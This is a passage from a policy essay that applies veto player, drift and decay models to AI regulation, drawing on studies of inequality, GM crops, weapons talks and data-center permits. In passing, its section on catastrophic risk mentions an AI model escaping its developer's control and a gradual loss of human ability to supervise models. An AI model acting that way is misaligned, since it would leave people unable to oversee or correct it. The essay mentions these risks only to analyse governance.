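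*Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) calls this second kind of change decay. Its model gives each policy a position, on which the players disagree, and a quality, which they all want to be high. Quality declines as the world changes, and a new law can restore it. In the basic version of the model, one player proposes laws and another can only accept or reject them.

Suppose the voter's favourite position is 30, the proposer's is 70, and the existing policy is at 30. Without decay, gridlock would be permanent, since any move would make the voter worse off. But suppose a year of decay makes the voter as much worse off as moving the policy 10 points from 30 would. The proposer can then offer to repair the policy on condition that it moves to 40. The voter agrees, being no worse off than with the decayed policy at 30.

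The next year the policy starts to decay again and the proposer makes another offer. The voter's loss from the policy's position is the square of its distance from 30, so a year of decay is equivalent to a loss of 100, and after *t* years the policy stands at 30 + 10√*t*. It reaches 50 after four years, 60 after nine and 70 after sixteen. Each concession is smaller than the last because the voter's loss rises faster as the policy moves further from 30.

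Callander and Martin conclude that decay breaks gridlock, so even a policy at the voter's favourite point can change. They also conclude that decay gives the agenda setter leverage, because the agenda setter takes the whole gain from repairing the policy. Since the players remove decay as soon as it appears, an observer might never see it and would wonder why the voter kept giving way.

The direction of change depends on who writes the bills. If the player at 30 proposes and the player at 70 votes, the same decay moves a policy from 70 towards 30. Supporters of light regulation who control the agenda could therefore use a danger that everyone recognises to loosen AI rules, for instance by tying a needed safety measure to the preemption of state laws.

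In the basic model, holding out does not help a voter who thinks ahead, because the policy would keep decaying until the voter had to give in, and the proposer knows this. If the harm gets worse the longer the players wait, the voter concedes even faster.

But foresight can make a voter reject a good law. Callander and Martin consider a case in which one new position offers much higher quality than any other, so both players would gain immediately by adopting it. A far-sighted voter still refuses, because once the policy has moved, later decay will let the proposer push it further. Some legislators may oppose a modest AI law for this reason, even if they like its contents.

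### Why slow decay builds up

So far, the players have repaired the policy immediately. Callander and Martin explain longer periods of inaction partly by the burden of making proposals and partly by temporal expertise, their term for learning about a change before others do. They usually give this advantage to the voter, whom they interpret as the president, because the executive branch runs the programmes and hears about problems first.

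The proposer then has to guess how much the policy has decayed. Suppose Congress asks for a move from 30 to 35, which would mean a loss of 25 for the voter. Leaving later years aside, a president who knows how much decay has occurred will accept if it has caused a loss of 50 and refuse if the loss is only 10. Congress can't tell how large the loss is until later, and by then there is new decay to guess about.

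Small amounts of decay tend to accumulate, while a large, sudden amount usually brings a quick response. Callander and Martin point out the irony that a slow crisis can do more damage than a sudden one before anyone acts. This problem disappears if the proposer is the better informed player, because the proposer then knows which offers the voter will accept.

AI developers usually learn about changes in AI first, and they hold no formal veto. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the world can't see what is happening inside AI labs. The company proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. If Congress and the president both saw these figures, they would be less likely to misjudge each other's offers. They would still depend on companies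 with a stake in what legislators conclude, which is one reason to have outsiders check the numbers. Anthropic says it plans to do this.

Callander and Martin also ask why legislators don't prevent decay with rules that update themselves. Congress did this for Social Security, whose benefits rise with inflation. But inflation is unusually easy to measure, and even so, experts disagree about which price index to use. A rule that tracked the frontier of AI would be harder to write because, as McCandlish argues, computing power has become a poor measure of it.

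An agency could make the adjustments instead, but the agenda setter would lose the leverage that decay provides. Callander and Martin suggest that legislators may restrict agencies partly to keep this leverage. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, however, the median restricts the agency to get a larger share of a bargain that still reduces fluctuations. Both explanations predict agencies with too little freedom, so the weak delegation in SB 53 is consistent with either.

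### Jobs, concentration and catastrophe

Whether a harm from AI counts as drift or decay depends on how it affects the veto players. A change could hurt most people and still be drift if one pivot, or the people that pivot represents, gained from it.

Job losses look mostly like drift. If AI lets companies do the same work with fewer people while unemployment insurance and tax law stay the same, the displaced workers lose income, but owners gain profits and customers may get lower prices. Legislators who represent those owners and customers have little reason to agree to larger benefits or a tax that pays for them.

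Galvin and Hacker's account then predicts a long stalemate in Congress, action in the more willing states, and new organisations to represent people whom existing unions don't cover. The first federal law would come late and restore only part of what workers had lost. The prediction changes if unemployment rises enough that falling sales and tax revenue hurt the winners too. Job losses would then be partly a case of decay, and whoever controlled the agenda could choose cash payments, retraining or subsidies for employers as the remedy.

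Market concentration fits drift even better, because the companies that grow more dominant gain directly and can spend part of the gain on keeping the law as it is. In theory, this makes gridlock harder to break each year. (How far data on inequality and gridlock support such a pattern is a separate matter.)

The market's concentration is less clear. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million operating worldwide. Much of the rest belonged to other large companies, such as Google and Meta, so the industry could still be concentrated even though these three developers had a low share. American competition law is broad enough for judges and enforcement agencies to apply it to new markets without a new statute, so gridlock in Congress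 might matter less in competition policy than it does for unemployment benefits.

Catastrophic risk seems the clearest case of decay, since almost nobody would gain from a catastrophe. SB 53 defines one as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Callander and Martin's model predicts that if every veto player believed this risk was growing under present law, some law would pass, on terms that favoured its author.

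Veto players disagree about how likely AI scaling is to cause a disaster. A legislator who thinks the risk is negligible expects another year of scaling under the same law to bring better medicine and a stronger economy. Developers and investors also receive much of the benefit from scaling but would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. The same growth in capability therefore makes the status quo worse for some veto players and better for others, so gridlock can continue.

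Evidence that changed the sceptics' minds would turn the dispute into one about decay, but it would probably have to be dramatic to do so quickly. A large, visible accident would be sudden decay, which gets an immediate response, while a gradual loss of the ability to supervise models would be slow decay, which accumulates. Responding quickly only to sudden decay is about the worst possible pattern if the risk grows gradually and the first visible accident is very large.

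### Where the models strain

Public control over AI does not fit well on one scale. A government might see everything a developer does but lack the power to stop it, or have the power to stop a release but learn about the danger only afterwards. Legislators could disagree about whether visibility or the power to intervene matters more, or trade one for the other, for example by offering developers fewer restrictions in return for full disclosure. A single line from 0 to 100 cannot represent such a trade. Callander and Martin add a second dimension, but they assume that everyone agrees about it, and in the case of catastrophic risk people do not.

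Callander and Krehbiel also assume that everyone learns how the world has changed before anyone votes. Suppose the outcome has fallen to 20, but the pivot at 30 believes it is 35. This pivot will veto any increase in control, though it would support one if it knew the facts. The error delays the law by a year or more without any change in preferences or voting rules. Callander and Martin relax this assumption only for the newest decay, since their proposer always learns of earlier decay once its effects appear. Nobody can count on learning this way about an AI risk that has no visible effects until an accident.

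The most serious problem with both models is that they let a new law reverse the effects of outside events. In the public-control example, a single vote moved the outcome from 20 back to 40. But some losses of control may be permanent. Legislators who forbid a company to release a dangerous model can't recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Suppose a law can stop the decline in control but not reverse it, and legislators look one year ahead. If control falls by 10 points a year, the pivot whose favourite outcome is 30 waits until control reaches 30 and then agrees to stop the decline. If control falls by 20 points a year, the same pivot can stop the decline at 40, which is 10 points above its favourite outcome, or let control fall to 20, which is 10 points below. It is indifferent and, by the usual convention, agrees to the law at 40.

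Suppose that control is falling by 20 points a year, but the pivot at 30 expects it to fall by only 10. When control is at 40, the pivot votes no because it expects control to reach 30, its preferred level, the following year. Control instead falls to 20 and can never rise again. The other two legislators permanently lose 20 points of control, and the pivot is no better off than if it had voted yes.

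## Evidence on who gains when legislation is blocked

The theory of drift implies that a veto helps whoever gains from changes already under way. Political scientists have tested a similar claim with data on American incomes, because by most measures the richest 1 percent's share has risen sharply since the 1970s, while Congress has often been too divided to respond.

### Top incomes and the filibuster

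*Conditional status quo bias and top income shares* (Enns, Kelly and colleagues, 2014) tracks the top 1 percent's share of income, before taxes and government benefits, from 1940 to the mid-2000s. It compares that share with the ideological distance between the median senator and the filibuster pivot, and with an index of how much legislation Congress passed, weighted by importance.

Enns and colleagues found that the top income share tended to rise when the pivot stood further from the median and when Congress passed less legislation, even after allowing for interest rates, financial deregulation and cuts in the top tax rate. Both relationships were stronger when the top share was already high. They argue that this is because rapidly growing inequality takes a larger change in policy to reverse, so inaction matters more.

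Kelly's later book, *America's Inequality Trap*, gives further estimates based on 67 yearly observations. An appendix, *Status Quo Bias Models*, reports five versions of the model. Each figure below is the percentage-point change in the top share associated with a one-unit increase in the previous year's filibuster distance or congressional output, when the top share is at its average.

| Version of the model | Filibuster distance | Congressional output |
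|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.16 | −0.04 |
| Main version plus party control of the House and Senate | 6.14 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Main version plus tax rates, deregulation and interest rates | 6.18 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Main version plus financial profits, union membership and GDP | 9.12 | −0.05 |
| Fewer variables | 7.71 | −0.04 |

"Not significant" means that chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero more than 5 percent of the time. With party control added, both estimates are still significant at the 10 percent level. The result for congressional output is somewhat more robust than the one for the filibuster.

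*How US Policymaking Institutions Reinforce Inequality and Favor the Status Quo* (2026), a Roosevelt Institute report by Kelly and Jana Morgan, helps put these numbers in proportion. Its index of congressional inaction, which seems to be the same index inverted, has a standard deviation of 14 points. A 14-point fall in output would go with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the top share the following year, or about one point if the share started one standard deviation (3.5 points) above its average. These figures are rough because the published coefficients have only two decimal places, but they are large for a single year, given that the top share ranged only from 9 to 23 percent over the whole period.

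The estimates offer less support for Tsebelis's general claim about the distance between veto players. Kelly's models include a "maximum preference distance", presumably the widest gap between the House, the Senate and the president, but it is not significant in any of them. When the top share is well above average, greater party polarization in the House is associated with a fall in that share. If every source of gridlock helped the rich, one would expect the share to rise.

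Kelly and Morgan found that inaction had no discernible effect when inequality was low. In Equitable Growth's *The effects of the filibuster on U.S. economic policymaking*, Kelly gives the example of the early 1950s, when Congress did little to advance President Truman's Fair Deal and inequality changed little as a result. Drift theory would predict this if incomes were not moving towards the top then. But the models use the level of inequality rather than whether it was rising or falling. In the early 1940s the top income share was still high but falling fast, so these results are only an indirect test of whether vetoes help the people a trend favours.

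### What one country's history can show

Each Congress lasts two years, so 67 yearly observations cover only about 34 Congresses. Kelly and Morgan report a correlation of 0.61 between congressional inaction and the top share from 1913 to 2007. But almost any two measures that fell in the middle of the century and rose after 1980 would be correlated. The immigrant share of the American population, for example, followed much the same path.

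Models of yearly changes reduce this problem but don't remove it. According to *Super rich benefit from 'status quo bias'* (Segelken, 2013), the filibuster distance and the top share also diverged between 1958 and 1976, more than a quarter of the period that Enns and colleagues studied.

Inequality may also cause gridlock. Kelly and Morgan think that each makes the other worse, but acknowledge that their finding does not prove causality. Kelly's book relies heavily on vector autoregression, a method that predicts each variable from its own past and the past of the others. To separate effects within a single year, researchers must assume which variable moves first, so Kelly tries alternative orderings in *Appendix to America's Inequality Trap*. This analysis helps to establish which changed first, but a third factor, such as growing foreign trade, could still have affected incomes before it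 affected Congress, or Congress before incomes.

Another problem is that the income measure leaves out taxes and benefits, so a blocked tax increase can affect it only indirectly, by changing what people earn. Economists also disagree about how much the top share has risen. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, favors Gerald Auten and David Splinter's lower estimate over an estimated increase of roughly 55 percent.

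Gridlock can stop laws that would help the rich as well as laws that would hurt them. Enns and colleagues found that financial deregulation and cuts in the top tax rate were associated with higher top income shares, and many of those changes required acts of Congress. Whether gridlock helps the rich overall therefore depends on which bills it stops.

In the Equitable Growth article, Kelly cites Emily DiVito's study of 49 bills on workers' power or corporate influence since 1947. Each won at least 50 votes to end debate in the Senate but fell short of 60. DiVito identified nine that would probably have become law if the Senate had approved them, and eight of these would have expanded workers' rights or limited corporate power. The list supports Kelly's argument, but it leaves out bills that Senate leaders never brought forward because they expected to lose.

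Comparisons with other countries can help separate the effect of American institutions from the effect of the period. Kelly and Morgan count one veto player in Britain and three in Switzerland, yet the top share rose sharply in Britain after 1980 and changed much less in Switzerland. The British government could cut top tax rates and weaken unions without anyone else's consent, so a government with few constraints can speed up a trend as well as reverse it.

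Kelly and Morgan cite cross-country research finding that governments with more veto players redistribute less. Ganghof criticises an influential index that Evelyne Huber and colleagues used in 1993. The index gives strong federalism and a strong second chamber twice the weight of a presidency or referendums. This raises the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best support the argument. Ganghof adds that researchers now have so many rival indexes that at least one is likely to be correlated with whatever they want to explain.

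### Who gained in particular cases

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Kelly and Morgan calculate that it would have been nearly $11 in 2025 if it had kept pace with inflation. Employers who pay the minimum have gained from this, though less in the many states that set a higher minimum.

Private equity and hedge fund managers have gained from an unchanged tax rule. They receive part of the profits they make for investors, called carried interest. Much of it is taxed as a capital gain, at a top income tax rate of 20 percent instead of the 37 percent on the highest salaries. The rule follows from the ordinary tax treatment of partnerships, and it mattered much less before these funds grew into a huge industry.

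The House passed bills to change the rule between 2007 and 2010, but the Senate never agreed. In 2017 Congress narrowed it slightly by requiring managers to hold most assets for three years instead of one. Senate Democrats tried to narrow it further in 2022 in a reconciliation bill, which a filibuster could not stop. But they needed all fifty of their votes, and Senator Kyrsten Sinema refused to support the provision.

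Galvin and Hacker describe a longer stalemate over labour law. Congress passed the Wagner Act, the main law on private-sector unions, in 1935 and last revised it in 1959. Legislators who sided with employers blocked later updates, and filibusters in 1992 and 1994 defeated bills that had majority support in both chambers. Union membership fell from about a third of private-sector workers in the 1940s to 6.4 percent in 2018, although the outdated law was not the only cause.

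The Wagner Act also limited what states could do instead, because the Supreme Court holds that the Act overrides state rules even on activities it only "arguably" covers. States passed many laws on pay and individual rights at work, but these did not give workers a way to bargain collectively. A federal AI law that overrode state laws and then went unamended for decades could limit states in the same way.

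In two of Galvin and Hacker's other cases, drift expanded programmes for poor or disabled people. The number of families receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which paid cash benefits mainly to single mothers, quintupled between 1962 and 1995, while the programme's basic structure stayed the same. Democrats controlled the House throughout and could prevent large cuts, so conservatives who wanted to replace the programme had to wait until 1996.

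Federal disability insurance covered 0.18 percent of the workforce in 1957 and 4.7 percent in 2016. Some of that growth came from officials reinterpreting the eligibility rules, especially after Congress passed a new law in 1984, rather than from drift. Business groups had opposed the programme from the start but mostly gave up as it expanded. Both cases fit the claim that vetoes help whoever the trend favours and count against the simpler claim that vetoes help the rich.

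Groups that gain from drift can also change sides. American health insurers had long resisted major reform, but their main market shrank between 2000 and 2007, as the share of workers with insurance from their employer fell by almost 10 percentage points. Hospitals were treating more patients who couldn't pay. Insurers and hospitals also feared that campaigners might win a government programme to replace private insurance. By 2010 parts of the industry were willing to work with Democrats on the Affordable Care Act, which left private insurance in place.

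### Drift in court

Drift isn't automatic, because people can ask judges to change how an old rule applies. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) distinguishes rules that freeze a number from rules that freeze a category. The $200 federal tax on machine guns freezes a number. When Congress set the tax in 1934, $200 was worth more than $4,000 in today's money, so inflation has helped gun buyers.

A legal category that stayed fixed while retail changed caused a long dispute over sales tax. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that a state could collect the tax only from companies with a physical presence there. As online shopping grew, sellers in other states gained an advantage over local shops, and state governments lost revenue. Congress could have changed the rule, and in 2013 the Senate passed a bill to do so, but the House never voted on it. The Court abandoned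 the rule itself in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), so sellers in other states lost the benefit of 26 years of drift without any act of Congress.

The states replaced the old rule with fixed thresholds, typically $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions in the state. As online trade grew, the transaction threshold covered more small businesses, and South Dakota repealed its own in 2023. SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is fixed in the same way.

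Lawsuits against outdated rules face several obstacles, according to *Litigating Policy Drift*. Judges are reluctant to update statutes on the legislature's behalf, and they value clear rules. People may not know which old law harmed them, and they have to show that it caused their injury. Legislators can also plausibly deny intending the harm.

Winning relief in court would be even harder for someone harmed by the lack of a federal AI statute than by an outdated one, because a judge would have no rule to strike down or reinterpret. The injured person could still sue the developer for damages, so courts may influence AI mainly through liability.

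### Tests of veto player theory

All these arguments assume that veto players make policy harder to change. Tsebelis tested this in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), using laws on working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. He expected coalitions of parties with very different views to pass fewer significant laws, and governments to pass more if they lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors. The data supported both predictions but included only 75 laws. Ganghof calculates that the most divided governments passed, on average, about one law fewer than single-party governments.

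Much of that difference came from four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them stayed in office for a very long time, so they had more time to pass laws. Without these four governments, the relationship is not statistically significant.

The test also does not place the status quo on the scale it uses for the parties, which is one reason Ganghof doubts that it could confirm or refute the theory. He suspects that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the crude measure of parties' preferences and kept the theory. If so, the test's success is not strong evidence for the theory either.

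Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) carried out a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They identified about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in thirteen countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, mainly by reading more than 1,000 reports on individual countries. They found no support for the theory among governments in general, but it did hold for minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. Among these, cabinets whose most extreme parties were further apart made fewer reforms.

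The difference makes sense because a minimal winning cabinet is the only kind in which all the governing parties must agree to pass a bill and their agreement is enough, provided their members vote together. A minority government also needs opposition votes, while a coalition with more parties than it needs can sometimes pass a bill without one of them. The theory seems to work when researchers count only the players whose refusal would stop a bill. In the US Senate, this means counting the filibuster pivot as well as the majority party.

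Angelova and colleagues also cite research by Robert Franzese and Daniel Treisman on deficits and inflation, which found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing levels. For deficits, this was true whether the levels were high or low. These findings support Tsebelis's view that vetoes have no inherent political direction and match his predictions for Italy and Switzerland.

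### When a shock changes what veto players want

Angelova and colleagues found that governments introduced more reforms when the economy was doing badly. One possible reason is that a crisis, like decay, makes the existing policy worse for everyone. Another is that a crisis changes people's minds about which policies work.

Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger studied how other rich countries responded when the United States cut its tax rates in 1986. Governments were under pressure to follow because companies and investors might otherwise move their money. Hallerberg and Basinger assumed that this pressure was roughly equal everywhere and found that countries with several veto players made smaller cuts than countries with one.

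Tsebelis took this as support for his theory, but Ganghof doubts it. If the American reform changed the minds of Labor governments in Australia and New Zealand, it should also have changed those of rival parties within each country. The number of veto players would then have made little difference, as Ganghof's research found. Australia's Senate can reject tax bills, which makes it a veto player that Tsebelis had not counted, but the government still got its cuts through.

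A visible AI disaster could lead senators who now block licensing to support it, so counting today's opponents is a poor way to predict what Congress would do after one.

However, the veto players would have to draw similar conclusions from the disaster. In 1986 finance ministers everywhere could see that capital might leave for countries with lower rates. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, one senator might want to restrict the most capable models, while another might want American companies to build better ones for defence. The shock would then move their preferred policies further apart.

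When a shock produces a law, the people who gained from the old rules can still influence its contents. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, but Kelly and Morgan point out that it did not break up the largest financial companies. Hedge funds, venture capital firms and insurers were among the businesses that escaped major changes.

None of these studies measures who gains when legislators block AI laws, so their results apply to AI only by analogy. Congress has voted on too few AI bills for a statistical test like Kelly's. State legislatures have considered many more, and a researcher could compare states that passed a bill with states where a similar one failed. But developers usually sell the same models throughout the country. If a safety law in California changes how a company tests its models, people in Texas get the safer models too, and comparing the two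 states would make the law seem to have had no effect.

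## When dispersed authority favors developers and when it favors restraint

The histories of the minimum wage and disability insurance suggest that a veto helps whoever keeps gaining while legislators do nothing. More generally, then, dispersed authority in AI policy favours whoever is allowed to proceed while the others disagree.

Dividing authority among more people makes disagreement more likely. This helps developers if the reversion point, or default, lets them release a model, and hurts them if it makes them wait for permission. Suppose five officials must all agree to change the default for a new AI model, and each independently agrees with a probability of 0.8. All five agree about 33 percent of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). A developer that may release by default therefore keeps that freedom 67 percent of the time, while one that must wait gets permission only 33 percent of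 the time. With ten officials, these figures become 89 and 11 percent.

### Dividing the power to act

These officials share a power to block. Authority is also dispersed when several actors can each go ahead alone. Suppose any of five companies could release a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent.

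| Number of actors | Chance of action if all must consent (0.8 each) | Chance of action if any one may act (0.1 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% |
| 10 | 11% | 65% |

In the United States, many people must agree to pass a federal law restraining AI developers, but scaling continues as long as one company keeps doing it.

The calculations assume that the actors decide independently. If ten officials all followed the same adviser, they would agree 80 percent of the time, as one official would. If ten companies all relied on the same safety test, the chance of a release would stay at 10 percent. Most real cases lie in between. Members of a party tend to vote together, so five veto players from one party may behave almost like one. A company that meant to wait may release a model because a competitor has just done so.

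The probabilities can also change during a negotiation, because a proposer can weaken a bill until the last opponent accepts it. The arithmetic therefore indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

Repeated opportunities make both release and passage more likely. If each of the five companies has a 10 percent chance of releasing the model every year, the chance of at least one release within three years is 79 percent. Similarly, a proposal that needs five consents would pass within three yearly attempts 70 percent of the time. But it is much less plausible that attempts to pass a proposal are independent, because an official who refused last year will probably refuse again. One release may also be enough to do lasting harm if people can download the model and keep it, whereas a legislature can repeal a law it regrets.

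### Commons and anticommons

James Buchanan and Yong Yoon compared the two arrangements in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000), an economics paper about property rights. In a commons, many people may use a resource and nobody can keep the others out, so they overuse it. In an anticommons, many people can keep others out, so the resource is underused. The legal scholar Michael Heller had made the anticommons well known with an example from Moscow in the 1990s. Shops stood empty, partly because so many people and agencies held rights over each one, while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside.

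Buchanan and Yoon use a car park as an example. Suppose a parking space is worth $12 when the car park is empty, and 10 cents less for every car in it. A single owner maximizing revenue admits 60 cars at $6 each and earns $360. If two delivery companies may each park as many vans as they like, each parks 40, because neither counts the crowding it causes the other. If drivers must instead buy a ticket from each of two sellers, each seller charges $4, because neither counts the customers the other loses. The total price is $8, and only 40 cars park.

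| Number of companies or sellers | Cars parked if every company may park freely | Cars parked if every seller must sell a ticket | Total value in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | $360 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | $320 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | $200 |
| 10 | 109 | 11 | $119 |

The losses are equal in this model, so Buchanan and Yoon regard the two problems as symmetrical. But the table includes only the value to people who use the car park or charge for it. A neighbour who dislikes traffic would much rather have ten ticket sellers than ten companies parking freely.

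People who think frontier models endanger others are in the neighbour's position. They would accept some underuse, and might not even call it a loss. Someone who expects the models to cure diseases would see every delayed model as a harm to patients. The comparison with property rights shows why requiring many permissions reduces activity, but not how much activity is desirable.

### The unilateralist's curse

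Dispersed authority can cause mistakes even when everyone wants the same thing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous scientific finding. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too optimistic. Because the most optimistic member can act without the others, the group acts more often than it should. The chance that somebody makes a large enough error increases with the size of the group.

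Bostrom and colleagues also recognise the reverse problem. When each member can veto a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group may abandon something worthwhile. The table above can illustrate both errors. If each of five people has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful action for a harmless one, somebody takes it 41 percent of the time. If each has a 20 percent chance of misjudging a good project, requiring unanimous consent blocks it 67 percent of the time.

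Their remedy is for members to give weight to the group's judgement, for example by discussing the matter first, deferring to an authority, or acting only if most of the others would approve. In a majority vote with these numbers, the five would support the harmful action less than 1 percent of the time and the good project 94 percent of the time.

There are about as many leading AI companies as people in this example. Khan (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposals for federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Companies may be worse placed than the well-meaning group in the theory because the first to act can earn more money, and this competition gives each an extra reason to believe that its model is safe. A majority vote among them would not help much if all five gained from a release and other people bore the risk.

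### Genetically modified crops

Europe and the United States regulated genetically modified (GM) crops from different starting points. The European Union forbids anyone to plant or sell a GM crop without authorisation. EU scientists assess the crop, the European Commission proposes a decision, and national governments vote on it by qualified majority. In 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new authorisations until the EU tightened its rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004.

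The American government decided in 1986 to regulate GM crops mainly under existing statutes. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration has treated most food from GM plants like other food and invited companies to consult it voluntarily. Developers still needed permission from other agencies for many field trials and for crops that produce their own pesticide, but they did not need a majority of state governments to approve each crop. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and these now account for more than 90 percent of the country's maize, soybeans and cotton.

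For more than a decade, EU farmers have grown only one GM crop commercially, the maize MON 810, which was authorised in 1998, just before approvals stopped. It covers less than 1 percent of the EU's maize area. Opponents of GM crops did not need a law banning the crops, because farmers could not plant them while governments disagreed.

European consumers were also more hostile to GM food, partly because the mad cow crisis had damaged their trust in regulators. The transatlantic comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference the authorisation rule caused.

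A comparison within the EU is more informative because it involves the same governments. They often fail to reach a qualified majority for or against importing a GM crop as food or animal feed. The decision then falls to the Commission, which usually approves the import, so the EU buys large quantities of GM soya for its livestock. Governments were also split over allowing farmers to plant a GM maize called 1507. In 2014, 19 of the 28 opposed it and only five supported it, but the opponents fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject it. The Commission could have approved the maize but did not. In 2015 the EU passed a law that lets individual countries ban the cultivation of GM crops.

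Disagreement among governments led to imports in one case and to no planting in the other. A rule requiring prior authorisation protects restraint only if the official who decides after a deadlock is reluctant to approve.

### AI workers as veto players

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) applies veto player theory to military AI. It identifies three players in the United States: the government, the managers of AI organisations and their employees. The status quo is that the AI community does little research on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets without a human decision. The government and some managers want more research, but many employees refuse, so the status quo remains.

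This use of the theory favours restraint because it treats a pattern of work, rather than the law, as the status quo. American law did not forbid the research, so if Belfield had treated the law as the status quo, employees who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons would have been the ones trying to change it.

Belfield's best example is Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The work became public in March 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract. Belfield suggests that managers and officials had believed they were in a two-player game and were unprepared for a third.

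The employees had no formal veto, however. Belfield follows Tsebelis in requiring a collective player to agree by majority rule, but the signatories were a small minority of the more than 80,000 people employed by Google's parent company. They succeeded because skilled researchers were hard to replace and public criticism could hurt a company that sells to consumers. This bargaining power, which Belfield discusses at length elsewhere in the paper, explains the outcome better than the veto does.

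Employees can also lose bargaining power without any change in the rules. Belfield expected more people to train in AI and warned that newcomers might share fewer of the community's values, but still judged that employees would broadly remain a veto player. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Even while the employees' objection held, it applied only to Google. The Pentagon turned to other contractors, including Palantir, and Project Maven continued. The government needed only one willing supplier, so a single company could have kept the programme going even if four others had refused.

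*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing this informal influence with a formal veto. Universities, funders and other institutions could stop the transfer or deployment of research when they identified a credible risk of military use. The proposal includes set triggers, a right of appeal and protection from retaliation, and it would give communities exposed to the weapons a binding vote.

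In a small model in the paper's appendix, each institution chooses how much restraint to exercise on a scale from 0 to 1. Restraint brings some prestige, but it has drawbacks, and less scrupulous competitors gain funding. Without such a veto, every institution settles at 0.15 under the model's default values. The model assumes that a veto would produce whatever level of restraint it enforces, so it doesn't show that a veto would work. It does illustrate why a veto at one university would achieve little if a rival could take the same grant. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that hostile actors could capture the body that holds the veto.

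### Consensus at the weapons talks

Far more players can block a proposal in international talks on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. Even if each party independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing to a proposal, all 128 would agree only 28 percent of the time.

Support for a treaty was broad before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for one, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from an existing draft text, including 66 parties to the convention. According to a UN transcript, an expert group had adopted a set of elements for an agreement by consensus on 4 September. The group reached consensus partly by leaving open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

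The conference failed to start treaty negotiations. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that more than 100 states want a new law. Seven of them had pushed to negotiate a treaty within a year. Talks will instead continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

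The expert group's mandate was due to end in 2026, which probably strengthened Russia's position. If the parties agreed on nothing, supporters of a treaty risked losing the forum as well as the negotiations. They were like voters who accept a large school budget because the alternative is to close the schools.

The consensus requirement has prevented a treaty, and in the meantime each country may go on building autonomous weapons, subject to the existing laws of war. This arrangement is about as unfavourable to restraint as possible, because any country can block a new rule and can build a new weapon without the others' consent. Humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy, Foulkes (2026) reports in *Killer robots*. The situation after two more years of talks will therefore probably differ from that of 2026.

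Supporters of a treaty can avoid a veto by negotiating in another forum. After parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines, governments that wanted one negotiated the 1997 treaty elsewhere, without a Russian or American veto. Governments did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. A country that loses its veto when the forum changes can still refuse to be bound by the new rule. The treaties may still have influenced countries outside them by making the weapons harder to defend politically.

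### Local permits for data centers

Developers need other people's consent when scaling requires a building. A large data center may need zoning approval, a grid connection, water and permission to run backup generators. Each refusal leaves the site as it was, so local vetoes favor restraint even when the people who use them are worried about noise or electricity bills rather than AI.

These vetoes have begun to stop and delay projects. In January 2026 the news site Heatmap counted at least 25 American data center projects that companies had cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts of power. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. Most of that amount was delayed, not blocked, and many of the projects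 would have served ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

A company that is blocked at one site can build somewhere else. Suppose a site needs five approvals, each granted independently with a probability of 0.8. The company has a 33 percent chance of getting all five. If it tries five such sites and needs only one, its chance of success rises to 86 percent. Developers can therefore scale quickly even when many actors can veto each site, provided there are enough sites.

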